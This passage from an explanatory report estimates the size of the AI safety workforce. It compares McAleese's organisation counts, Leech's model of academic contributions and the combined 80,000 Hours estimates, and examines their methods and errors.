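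Even so, most of the growth was real. The organisations that started after 2022 had 433 FTEs, more than the entire 2022 count. They included the UK institute, with 75 FTEs across both tables, and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, with 50 between them. Among the organisations on the 2022 list, non-technical staff more than doubled, although the Leverhulme Centre's disputed increase from 4 to 25 accounts for nearly a quarter of that rise.

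### The dispute over 2015

McAleese also estimated the field's size in earlier years, for which he had no staff lists. He had only each organisation's founding year and present-day staff count, so he needed a rule to estimate the years in between.

In 2022 he assumed that each organisation's staff had grown in a straight line since it began. Under that assumption, an organisation that started with one person in 2015 and had ten in 2025 would have had five or six in 2020. In 2025 he made the simpler assumption that each organisation had always had as many staff as it had that year, so the same organisation would have had ten people from the start.

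The new rule gave about 50 technical FTEs in 2015. A reader who was around the field that year recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, and asked whom McAleese was counting. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. DeepMind started in 2010 and had 30 FTEs in the 2025 table, so the rule assigned it 30 safety FTEs from its first year.

The two rules give different totals when applied to the 2025 table. Five of its entries date from 2015 or earlier: MIRI, FHI, DeepMind, the Czech company GoodAI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their staff add up to 56 if numbers are assumed constant, and to about 25 if each entry is assumed to have grown in a straight line from one person. The lower total matches what the reader remembered.

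Straight-line growth still gives DeepMind about 11 FTEs in 2015, although Farquhar's record of the field's finances put its technical safety staff at three or four at the end of 2016. The rule may also undercount other organisations, which would offset this error. McAleese noted that the rule, which assumes steady hiring, would be wrong for an organisation that grew quickly after its founding and then stopped. But a total of 25 also fits the spending for 2015, which would have paid for 11 to 26 researchers, depending on the cost of each. The participant's upper limit of 30 is much better supported than McAleese's 50.

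### Whether the count is still too low

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and in 2025 he put it above 100. The reader suggested that each time McAleese updated his list, he found people who had already been working on safety for years, which would mean the 2025 count also missed some. Judging by the past revisions, the reader thought the true number for 2025 was probably 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's 604 technical FTEs, or about 900 to 1,200.

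McAleese called this a good observation and said the revisions may have come from including more organisations and switching to the rule that staff numbers stay constant. He didn't estimate the remaining undercount.

The change of rule explains nearly all of the reader's example. In the 2025 table, the organisations that existed by 2016 have 108 FTEs. Only two of them, Yampolskiy and Owain Evans's group Truthful AI, weren't on the 2022 list, and together they have four FTEs. If McAleese had kept assuming straight-line growth, his longer list would have given about 34 researchers for 2016, still below 50. So the revision for that year is almost no evidence of how many people he tends to miss.

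The lists themselves are better evidence. In 2022 McAleese missed or left out technical organisations that had 143 FTEs three years later, about half his 2022 total. If they had half that many in 2022, he missed the equivalent of about a quarter of his total, or less if he counted some of their people in his "other" row. A similar miss in 2025 would put the true number of technical FTEs at around 750, or 900 at the high end. He may have missed a smaller share in 2025 because he searched more thoroughly, but there were also many more small organisations to find. The reader's lower figure of 50% is therefore possible for people at safety organisations, but 100% would require counting researchers who work elsewhere.

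### Growth rates and the 2022 forecast

McAleese fitted exponential curves to his yearly figures for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. The FTE rate is too low because of the same constant-staff rule that made the 2015 figure too high. Under that rule, the field had 50 FTEs in 2010, including 30 at DeepMind, which had only just started. A field that began with a handful of FTEs would have had to grow much faster to reach 604 by 2025. If it had 30 people in 2015, the participant's upper limit, it would have had to grow by 35% a year.

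The growth rate for organisations doesn't depend on staff numbers, but it does depend on finding organisations that have closed. In 2025, a lab that is still hiring is easier to find by web search than one that closed in 2017. Any closed organisations that McAleese missed would make the counts for the early years too low and the growth rate too high.

His growth rate for non-technical work is harder to interpret. He reported growth of about 30% a year, but also found that a straight line fitted the data well. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the field gets larger. The 30% can at most be an average over the period, and it doesn't support a forecast that the non-technical field will keep growing at that rate.

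One reader thought the curves were starting to level off in 2025. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, before the year's remaining organisations had started. New organisations also take time to appear online, so any such count will show a slowdown in its latest year that may disappear in the next update.

In 2022, McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers was growing by 28% a year, and his curve gave 484 for 2025. His 2025 count was 604, and he put the forecast's error at about 20%. But the new count used a longer list of organisations, so part of the gap does not reflect growth. Without the 143 FTEs at older organisations that were missing from the 2022 list, the 2025 figure is 461. The data behind the forecast also included 50 people from the Alignment Forum who had no other affiliation. If there were still 50 such people in 2025, adding them gives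 a comparable figure of 511, and the forecast was about 5% too low.

That accuracy was partly luck, because the forecast started too low and probably grew a little too fast. Its curve passed through about 200 researchers in 2022, when McAleese had just counted 277. Assuming his "other" row stayed at 80 people, the technical field grew from 277 to about 541, counted on the same basis as the 2022 list, or 25% a year. This is probably the best growth rate from the two studies, since it compares similar groups and doesn't need a rule for estimating past numbers.

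The forecast for organisations was far too low. McAleese had estimated growth of 14% a year and expected the number of technical organisations to double from 20 to 40 by 2029. By September 2025 there were 67, or about 46 without the older ones he had missed. Many of the new organisations had fewer than five people, which is why the forecast for researchers could still be nearly right.

### The 2026 survey for MATS

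In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to find every organisation working on AI safety and estimate its headcount and annual spending. The contractor worked almost entirely from public information and described the experience in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). The notes don't give a total, but MATS was expected to publish one in a formal report later that year. If McAleese's technical count kept growing at his 21% rate, it would have reached about 730 by September 2026.

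The notes help to check individual rows in McAleese's tables. He listed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network through which Chinese institutions take part in international discussions of AI risk, with ten FTEs. According to the contractor, it has no staff and almost no budget, because the people who speak for it work for its member institutions. McAleese also listed Chinese organisations separately, so some of these people could be counted twice.

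The contractor also found large omissions. McAleese didn't list Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington lobbying group whose 34 employees would have made it the third-largest organisation in his non-technical table. He also left out Safe Superintelligence, a company that had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees. The company publishes almost nothing about its research, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 50 work on safety and how many on making AI more capable.

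Double-counting was a problem for people as well as organisations. The contractor noticed one man in senior positions at four different organisations, and learned that he had funded many safety groups and often became an adviser or leader at the ones he supported. Someone adding up staff pages would count him four times. Staff pages also omitted the contractor, who had spent many paid hours on the survey.

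Abandoned projects are another source of error. The contractor found many websites with a statement about the importance of AI safety, a contact address and no sign of any work since. A search tool for AI safety organisations will return these along with the active ones. McAleese visited each website, which would have caught some of them, but an abandoned organisation can look the same as one that is working without publishing. The contractor used one such site as an example, then heard that its founders might be working privately.

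The hardest cases in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* were organisations that do only some AI safety work. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, also covers climate change, global health and pandemic prevention, and an estimated 10% to 25% of its funding and effort goes to people working on AI risk. If it had eight staff, it would add 0.8 to 2 FTEs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, some of them unrelated to AI, and also pays living stipends to some researchers. Counting all its staff would overstate the work on AI, and counting the people it pays could count some of them twice if their groups are also listed. The contractor expected such organisations to become much more common as concern about AI spreads.

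## Estimates that include academics and part-time safety work

McAleese built his tables from lists of safety organisations, so the tables omit most people who do safety work elsewhere, such as a professor who spends one day a week studying how neural networks reach their answers. Nobody knows how many such people there are. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, estimated in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that academics who never described their work as AI safety might contribute about as much to it as everyone who did.

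### Why part-time work is hard to count

Universities record contracts and teaching loads, but not how many hours a researcher spends on each topic. In 2014, Muehlhauser could count part-time researchers as fractions of a full-time one only because he knew nearly all of them. Many people who write about AI safety have another main occupation. Leech found that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and as far as he knew only 37 of them worked full-time on safety. If the same share of the roughly 80 unaffiliated forum authors in McAleese's 2022 count worked full-time, about 31 of them would have been full-time researchers, and the other 49 would have contributed an unknown amount of part-time work.

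A lot of relevant work goes by other names. Robustness research tries to keep systems reliable when their inputs are noisy or someone has tampered with them. Verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, and interpretability research examines what happens inside a trained network. People in these fields usually publish as ordinary computer scientists. Leech's example was the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of these topics in 2020 without mentioning AGI. McAleese's 2025 total includes 20 FTEs for the centre, so adding an estimate like Leech's to it would count some of the centre's researchers twice.

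Counting everyone who works on a relevant topic would instead give too high a number. A reader of Leech's post who worked with medical AI thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the systems work, and that most of it aimed to make users trust a system. If that is right, a count of everyone in that field would be at least ten times too high for this purpose.

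Another forum user spent about two hours reading academics' papers and websites, and found their work easy to summarise but their motives hard to work out. This matters for narrow counts such as Hilton's, which left out work that helps with existential risk only indirectly. One reader objected that this ignored many researchers whose work was "technically indistinguishable" from the work he counted. If two people developed the same method for detecting deception in a language model, a count based on motive would include only the one who worried about extinction.

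### How Leech's model works

Leech used "EA safety", after the effective altruism movement, for work at places like MIRI and FHI, on the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, and by independent researchers. He thought perhaps a third of this work took place at universities. To avoid counting that third twice, he left the best-known academic safety groups, including FHI and CHAI, out of his academic total.

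The topics he considered relevant came from machine learning, robotics and game theory. They included transparency, parts of the research on algorithmic fairness, and corrigibility (designing systems that accept correction from people). He thought work in social science or decision theory could matter just as much, but his model covered only academic computer scientists working on AI. He estimated that there were 84,000 to 103,000 of them. He also left out companies, whose AI research was about a tenth the size of academic research, measured by number of papers.

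He then estimated the share of this work that was relevant to controlling AGI:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present-day systems safer. CS is the fraction of capability work that also helps with present-day safety. SL is the fraction of present-day safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the size of the relevant workforce.

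Leech said none of these values was obvious and invited readers to replace his guesses with their own. To take invented numbers, if C is 80%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are both 10%, then SR is 1.3%, and a field of 90,000 academics would supply 1,170 relevant researchers. If SL were 1% instead, the field would supply 117. SL appears in both terms of the formula, so the total is proportional to it. People in the field also disagree about SL more than about any of the other values.

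For SL, Leech needed to assume only that at least some work on current systems will carry over to AGI. He acknowledged that the relevant share would be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems.

Finally, he assumed that an hour of this academic work was worth 80% less than an hour of research aimed directly at AGI. He meant this discount to be harsh. It accounted for paperwork, pressure to publish often, and most of these academics not trying to solve the problem. He left out academia's advantages, such as government funding, influence on policy, and senior researchers who can train students.

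With the discount, the 1,170 researchers in the example would do as much good as 234 people working directly on AGI safety. The 234 is a measure of impact, so the workforce estimate is still 1,170. That is too high as a count of FTEs, because the formula treats each academic as a full-time AI researcher, although many also teach. If teaching and administration took half their time, the 1,170 would be 585 FTEs.

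### What the model found

Leech concluded that the academic contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as EA safety's. His confidence interval was "vast", though its lower end was above zero, and he told readers not to trust the averages. He was confident that academics made a notable contribution, but not in any particular figure. Hilton later adapted the model to a narrower definition, and his 90% interval for technical safety still ran from 125 to 1,848 FTEs.

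The conclusion is easier to defend than the numbers because it holds even if only a small share of academic work is relevant. One annual review of the field covered about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019, most of them in or near EA safety. Matching 110 people after an 80% discount would take 550 academics, or between 0.5% and 0.7% of Leech's total. Someone who accepts the discount and thinks that one in 100 hours of academic AI research helps with AGI safety should therefore agree with his conclusion.

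Leech's organisation-by-organisation count of people in EA safety was uncertain too. In 2022 a reader compared some of his figures with staff pages. Leech had 34 people at FHI, where the reader counted four in the AI safety group, and 40 at MIRI, whose website listed nine research staff. Leech replied that the numbers were out of date. He had expected a training programme at FHI to grow, and people connected to MIRI had told him it employed many more people than its website showed. Overcounting EA safety makes academia look smaller by comparison, so these errors don't weaken his conclusion.

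In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), McAleese estimated that academic spending on AI safety was anywhere from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on whether he included academics outside effective altruism. At FHI's cost of $128,000 per researcher, that would pay for between two and 500 people. His best guess was about $1 million, enough for eight, because he believed funders linked to effective altruism already paid for most academic safety groups. He then raised his figure for 2023 to $11 million, or 86 researchers, to account for a programme at the US National Science Foundation. These totals are low partly because they exclude money from funders linked to effective altruism, so they wouldn't count a professor with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

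### Is AI safety less neglected than advocates say?

Leech was responding to figures that advocates used to show how few people worked on AI safety. These included Wiblin's estimate of fewer than 100 people and Farquhar's figure of $9 million for 2017, which left out work on verification or transparency done for other reasons. Leech argued that capability research overlaps with short-term safety, and short-term safety with long-term safety, so some of this work counts. EA safety was so small that even a little overlap with a field as large as academic AI would change the total considerably.

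If academia added the equivalent of 110 researchers to an explicit field of 110, a newcomer's estimated contribution would halve under the logarithmic model of progress. Leech didn't think this should change anyone's priorities, because the field would still be tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities.

Todd replied that the same was true of most problems. 80,000 Hours' guidance gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical researchers studying something else. Indirect help therefore makes AI safety a lower priority only if AI safety receives more of it than other problems do. Todd thought AI safety probably did receive more than climate change, where much more effort goes directly to the problem. Another reader said it would be odd to call animal welfare well staffed just because many academics study animals.

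Todd's point is a good one for anyone choosing between causes, but it doesn't make a low count correct. Leech answered that people planning safety research also need to know the absolute number and whether thousands of capable people are about to join them. A large total can also hide gaps. One reader noted that some parts of AI safety can't replace one another, so thousands of people working on robustness would help little if the problem also required a theory of how systems acquire goals and nobody was working on one.

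### Objections about relevance and productivity

Commenters mainly objected that Leech's discount was too small. One reader gave him about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought that aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people intend) probably required focused attention. The reader estimated that EA safety had produced around 70% of the valuable work. If 110 people produced that 70%, academia's 30% would equal the work of 47 such people. Divided among the 1,170 academics in the invented example, that gives each academic 4% of the value of a dedicated researcher, a discount of 96% instead of 80%.

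To check his model, Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. The same reader objected, naming two pieces of EA safety work from 2019 alone that seemed more important to them. Leech replied that he hadn't searched systematically, and that if someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could find nine, there were probably many more. Neither list is much use for measuring productivity, because each was one person's selection from memory.

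Vojta Kovařík, whom Leech had thanked for comments on the post, was unsure how much it mattered whether researchers had the long-term problem in mind. He thought that not having it in mind might make their work only 10% less useful, but he wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. In the invented example, academia would be worth 1,053 dedicated researchers with a 10% loss and 23 with a 98% loss. If the loss was that large, he thought, persuading academics to work on the problem deliberately would be very valuable, so he didn't conclude that people should ignore academia.

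Another reader pointed out that mainstream research often advances capabilities at least as much as safety. A technique that makes a model more reliable may also let companies deploy a more powerful one sooner. Leech's model included the safety benefit of such work but subtracted nothing for the added capability. That subtraction matters for judging the work's overall effect on safety, though not for counting the people who do it.

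Leech added his own caveats. He had treated all universities outside EA safety as equally good places for this work, which he knew was false, and had assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. He also didn't know how often scientists solve a problem by accident. After reading the comments, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That is fair if the argument is only that academic work adds something important. His stronger claim, that academic work rivals EA safety, depends on the discount, which nobody in the discussion had data on.

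Later evidence on how much relevant work academics do is mixed. For a 2024 review of AI safety research, Leech and his team searched conference papers and found underappreciated academic work, "but less than I hoped". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. If the complaints are fair, academics had already done some of the same work under another name.

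Leech also expected universities to do more safety research and eventually dwarf EA safety. He was partly right. Transformer found that the subject had become popular in computer science departments, but that more and more of the work was happening at companies and non-profits, which have more money and computing power. Some of the academic growth may be existing work under a new label. Student demand has led some language-processing researchers to take up interpretability, and those who already did similar work can be counted as safety researchers without changing their research much.

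### Staff of safety organisations and people working on safety

The disagreement came up again in 2025, when the member of CHAI told McAleese that he had counted the staff of safety organisations, not everyone working on safety. The member expected the safety workers McAleese had missed to outnumber the staff he had counted who did other work.

McAleese agreed and gave the example of a language model researcher who splits their time between running ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. The member replied that McAleese was also missing people who worked almost entirely on safety but didn't call it that or belong to a safety organisation. Asking the listed organisations how their staff spend their time would miss both groups.

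The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, by contrast, was overcounted. Perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs belonged in the count, mainly a group studying AI risk and much of a programme that evaluates AI systems and advises policymakers.

Other broad institutes may have the same problem. The Leverhulme Centre, CSET, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute had 75 FTEs between them in McAleese's table. If a quarter of those belonged there, which is an assumption for the other three, the non-technical total would fall by only 56, or 11%. This kind of overcount can't exceed the number of staff listed, but the number of people left out can.

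A stricter definition would remove many more people. In *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nguyen and peterbarnett argue that most people in AI safety don't work on aligning superintelligent AI. They say that roughly the only people who do are at the Alignment Research Center, which had four FTEs in McAleese's 2025 table, and a newly announced group called Sequent, along with some scattered individuals. They describe testing models for dangerous capabilities as indirect work. Three organisations that McAleese listed under evaluations had 100 technical FTEs between them. Nguyen and peterbarnett allow that some research on current models may help with aligning superintelligent AI, so a count based on their definition would still need to estimate part-time contributions.

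### How much part-time work could add

An example with invented inputs shows how much the estimate depends on the share of time academics spend on safety. Suppose that 5,000 academics outside the listed organisations do some technical safety research, which would be 5% or 6% of the AI academics in Leech's model.

| Average share of time on safety | Hours in a 40-hour week | FTEs added | Total with McAleese's 604 technical FTEs |
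|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 100 | 704 |
| 10% | 4 | 500 | 1,104 |
| 30% | 12 | 1,500 | 2,104 |

The headcount is 5,000 in every row, but the number of FTEs added varies by a factor of 15. Part-time academics would add little to McAleese's total at 2%, but at 30% they would do more than twice as much safety research as everyone he listed.

The average also doesn't show how the time is distributed. An average of 2% could mean that all 5,000 people spend 48 minutes a week on safety, or that 100 of them work on it full-time and the other 4,900 not at all. Both come to 100 FTEs, but the 100 full-time researchers would probably achieve more, since it is hard to make progress on a difficult problem in 48 minutes a week. A headcount of people who spend at least 10% of their working time on safety, the minimum Eustat uses for part-time researchers, would be zero in the first case and 100 in the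 second.

### What a time-use survey would need to ask

Leech and McAleese both had to guess how people divide their time. A survey could replace those guesses, but no one appears to have published one that measures how much time AI researchers spend on safety. It would need to sample AI researchers in general, for example people who publish at large conferences, because a survey of people who already identify with AI safety would miss those who do some safety work but don't identify with the field.

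The survey should first ask how many hours respondents worked over the past year and how many of those went to research. It should then ask them to divide their research time among specific projects, before any mention of AI safety. Someone who works on verification might answer "none" to a question about safety but describe a project that a broad definition includes. Later questions could ask which harms each project is meant to prevent, and whether the respondent would have done it without concern about advanced AI. Analysts could then calculate broad and narrow totals from the same data.

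Respondents would also have to name their employer and any safety organisations they work with, so that analysts could remove people McAleese had already counted. Individuals would need to remain anonymous in the published results. Leech had met several academics who were interested in AGI alignment but had shown no public sign of it, possibly because they worried about seeming strange to colleagues.

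The sample wouldn't have to be large. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 academics in the example replied, they spent an average of 10% of their time on safety, and the standard deviation was 20 percentage points. The standard error would be 20/√400, or one percentage point. A 95% interval would run from about 8% to 12%, or 400 to 600 FTEs, instead of 100 to 1,500.

That calculation assumes that the people who reply are typical, but researchers interested in safety would be more likely to reply. If only a fifth of those contacted replied and the rest spent no time on safety, the true average would be 2%, and the estimate would fall from 500 FTEs to 100. To check for this, the surveyors could pick a small random sample of the people who hadn't replied and keep contacting them until most answered.

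## The combined estimates of 80,000 Hours

McAleese counted people at safety organisations, and Leech tried to add the academics who work elsewhere. In January 2023 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours averaged versions of both estimates with a third based on a public database. He concluded that about 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

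80,000 Hours has a stake in the count, since it recommends careers in AI risk above almost everything else, partly because so few people work on it. Its 2026 guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, says that readers who switch to AI risk could be among the first 10,000 people to work on it. A low count makes that advice more attractive, but since 2025 the organisation has argued that the best-known count is probably too low.

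### Whom Hilton counted

Hilton made a rougher first estimate in 2022, spending three to four hours on it and using only the database. His *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put the total at about 300 people, two-thirds of them technical researchers, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500.

One reader asked why there were only 300 people when the effective altruism movement had treated AI as a priority for most of a decade. Hilton answered that he was using a strict definition, which excluded the time he had spent writing about the problem and everyone else at 80,000 Hours. He also thought that almost everyone working on existential risk from AI belonged to effective altruism, which had perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 committed members focused on existential risk or the long-term future. Three hundred would be a large share of them, 15% to 30%. But someone who assumes that almost everyone in the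 field belongs to the movement could easily miss people outside it.

Hilton's stated rules for the 2023 estimate were to measure FTEs and to include researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. He left out machine-learning engineers who built systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them. He also left out people who might lower AI risk indirectly, for example by improving how institutions make decisions or by making war between great powers less likely.

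Hilton counted none of the wider work on AI safety and ethics, though it was the hardest to exclude because he thought much of it was relevant to existential risk.

### The three inputs

For the first input, Hilton judged how many FTEs at each organisation in AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations in AI safety, worked directly on existential risk. For the second, he took the model from *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* and changed the share of academic computer science that counted as relevant, to fit his own rules. He also added academics outside computer science, whom Leech had left out. The third input was McAleese's 2022 count, with minor changes to how it categorised organisations.

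| Input | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's model, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The AI Watch and McAleese totals are almost identical, but the AI Watch estimate has 71 fewer technical FTEs and 70 more governance FTEs. Hilton may have put some of the same people in different categories, or the totals may match only because two unrelated differences cancelled out.

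Hilton averaged each column with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

Technical = ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

Governance = ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, and Hilton reported around 400, about three-quarters of it technical.

A geometric mean suits quantities that people tend to misjudge by a factor. If the true number is 400, someone who is too low by a factor of two will say 200, and someone too high by the same factor will say 800. The ordinary average of their answers is 500, while the geometric mean is 400. Hilton also assumed his uncertainty was roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. Taking a geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms and converting the result back to an ordinary number.

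The type of average made little difference, since ordinary averages of the two columns add up to 458. The choice of inputs mattered more, since the total falls to about 340 without the input adapted from Leech.

The Leech input is so much larger because it includes academics outside the listed organisations, so averaging it with the other two is questionable. If those academics do direct work on existential risk, the other two inputs are too low, and Hilton should have added the academics to a count of organisations. If they don't, the Leech input is too high. The total of 419 falls between the count with these academics and the count without them, and matches neither. It would have been clearer to average AI Watch and McAleese for the organisations, then give a separate figure for academics with its own range.

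### How much error the inputs share

The three inputs also overlap. They all include MIRI and FHI, so misjudging how many people at either group work on AI safety can affect all three. Hilton applied the same personal judgement about direct work each time. His earlier figure of 300 may also have influenced McAleese, who listed it among past estimates when he made his own count.

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they differ from one another. To see how much this affects the interval, one can convert each 90% interval into a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale:

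s = ln(upper bound ÷ lower bound) ÷ 3.29

For the three technical inputs, s is 0.59, 0.82 and 0.49. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is √(0.59² + 0.82² + 0.49²) ÷ 3, or about 0.37. If all three are always wrong in the same direction and to the same degree, the standard deviation is the average of the three values of s, about 0.63.

Repeating this for governance and adding the bounds gives a total of about 230 to 760 if the errors are independent, and about 150 to 1,150 if they are fully shared. Hilton's interval of 200 to 1,000 is between these ranges in width, so it allows for a good deal of shared error, but not for people whom all three sources missed.

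### The AI Watch database

Issa Rice built AI Watch with data from three other contributors, one of whom, Vipul Naik, also paid for part of the work. The database can record each position a person has held, with its start and end dates, its subject and its connection to AI safety, but most of these details are missing. After the last update, in May 2023, the site listed 7,982 positions. Only 141 of them had a subject, which was technical research for 50, and 5,819 had no end date.

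Without end dates, readers can't easily tell current staff from people who left years ago. AI Watch lists 178 people under MIRI, whose own website listed nine research staff in 2022. OpenAI has the longest list, with 326 people, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and many employees with no obvious connection to safety research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears under nine organisations and Bostrom under seven, so adding up the lists would count each of them many times.

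The database was also falling behind when Hilton used it. It lists 801 positions that began in 2021 but only 397 that began in 2022. The field was growing at the time, so the drop almost certainly comes from slower data entry. Rice explained on the site that the funder was mostly paying for updates to organisations already listed. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post couldn't find several newer groups in the database, including the Alignment Research Center, Conjecture and Apart Research.

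Former staff and duplicate entries in the database make a total too high, while missing organisations make it too low. Hilton acknowledged both problems. Because the database rarely showed who did safety research, he had to estimate the number for each organisation himself. His figure of 347 is therefore closer to a sum of an informed insider's guesses than to a count of database records.

### Support staff

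Hilton made a separate estimate for what 80,000 Hours calls complementary roles. The term includes operations managers, journalists and people who earn money to donate, but his method covered only support staff at the listed organisations. Where AI Watch had enough data, he calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022, then used the average to estimate support staff for the whole field. The mean estimate was 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

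The upper end of that interval is more than a thousand times the lower end. The whole field must have had more than two support workers, since a single medium-sized charity does. The low end is probably a result of the ratios varying so much between organisations that his calculation included the possibility that nearly everyone was a researcher. We can infer from the interval that there were probably fewer than about 2,400 support staff, but little else about their number.

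Wiblin's 2017 rule of thumb, that around half the staff at a research organisation do other essential work, gives a more useful figure of about 400 support staff for 400 direct workers. With either figure, leaving out support staff makes a large difference to the total. In 2022 Hilton told a reader that whether to count an organisation's operations team, and similar questions, mattered much less than errors in the data. By his own later figures, counting support staff would raise the total from about 420 to nearly 1,200.

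### Why Hilton stopped after two days

The 2023 estimate took Hilton about two days. He stopped there because he doubted that more work would change anyone's decisions. The total had risen by a third since his first attempt, but the field looked highly neglected at either figure. More time wouldn't have fixed the gaps in the data, and he would still have had to judge what counted as direct work.

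This is reasonable for someone choosing a career. In the logarithmic model of progress, a newcomer's expected contribution is a quarter lower if the field has 400 people rather than 300. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about whether any particular research will succeed.

The difference between 300 and 400 matters more to people who want to measure growth. Hilton stressed that the change came from a better estimate, and that the number of researchers had not changed much. Yet *Loss of control*, 80,000 Hours' current introduction to the problem, still compares 300 people in 2022 with 1,100 in 2025. That is growth of 54% a year, while starting from 400 gives 40%.

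Precision also matters for judging how close the field is to being large enough. A reader asked Hilton whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed like the minimum, judging by what similar problems had required in the past. If he is right, a field of 1,000 is much too small and a field of 3,000 might be nearly big enough, so it would be worth spending more than two days to find out which number is closer to the truth.

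### From 400 to "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours has not published another estimate as detailed as Hilton's. Its later pages give several figures that seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different groups of people.

| Published | Figure | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | People working directly on existential risk from AI |
| January 2023 | 400 | The same group, in FTEs |
| 2025 | Over 1,000 | Technical and non-technical staff of safety organisations |
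| 2026 | Around 1,000 | People researching AI alignment and control |
| 2025 and 2026 | A few thousand | People working on major AI risks of several kinds |

Fenwick and Qureshi (2025), in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, cited a recent analysis that counted over 1,000 people working on AI safety. They thought this might be an undercount, because it included only organisations that explicitly called their work AI safety. They estimated that a few thousand people worked on major AI risks, though not all of them focused on power-seeking AI. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours repeated the argument and gave the analysis's total as 1,100, which is McAleese's figure.

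80,000 Hours' explanation for the undercount is only partly right, because McAleese also listed broader organisations such as the AI Now Institute. Its total of a few thousand could include both the academics and organisations he missed and people working on a wider set of risks, but it has not said how many people it adds for each reason.

The mismatch is clearer in the 2026 guide, which puts the number of people researching alignment and control at around 1,000. Control means limiting the damage if alignment fails. A footnote cites McAleese's count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers. Most alignment and control research is technical, so this count supports a figure of 600 at most. The other 500 include campaigners and EU officials.

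The guide also estimates that only tens of people focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. If so, they account for almost none of the difference between 1,100 and a few thousand. Most of the additional people must then work on other risks, such as misuse, or work on loss of control at places McAleese didn't list.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in recruiting and training people for the field, compares a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 with over a thousand in 2025 and describes this as growth of 3000%. The first figure comes from Todd and the second from McAleese. If the first is Todd's estimate of 30, the comparison mixes scopes, because that estimate covers only technical researchers while the later figure also includes policy staff. The number of technical researchers would have grown from 30 to McAleese's 604, or by about 1,900%.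 Even this may be too high if Todd underestimated the number for 2017, as he first did for 2022.

The same guide contains some of the best evidence for a total above 1,100. BlueDot Impact has run AI safety courses since 2021. Over 7,000 people have taken them, and close to 1,000 of those students now hold full-time roles in the field. If the whole field had 1,100 people, about nine in ten would be former BlueDot students, which is hard to believe because many researchers in the field started before 2021. If half the field had taken a BlueDot course, the total would be about 2,000, and if a quarter had, about 4,000. These shares are guesses, and the roles may include operations or recruitment jobs that a count of researchers would exclude, but a total of a few thousand looks plausible.

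Trainees could add several hundred more FTEs. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, estimated that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. If each spent twelve weeks on a full-time programme, they would contribute about 460 FTEs over the year, equal to three-quarters of McAleese's technical count. Hilton's rules would probably exclude most of them, because they are still building skills.

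To show how small the field is, 80,000 Hours compares it with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. These figures include all staff, even fundraisers and administrators, so a fair comparison for 2023 would have used Hilton's direct workers and support staff together, or nearly 1,200 people. That is still far fewer than either organisation employs.

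### The unpublished estimates

A reader of Todd's newsletter asked whether anyone had analysed how many people work on each type of AI risk. Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, but "unfortunately they haven't been published". From his own knowledge of the organisations, he was fairly confident that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He thought many of the other main risks received less attention.

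The commissioned estimates do not appear to have come out since. In early December 2026, 80,000 Hours still cited the 2025 total of 1,100 in *Loss of control*. Its own estimate was "a few thousand", given without a breakdown.

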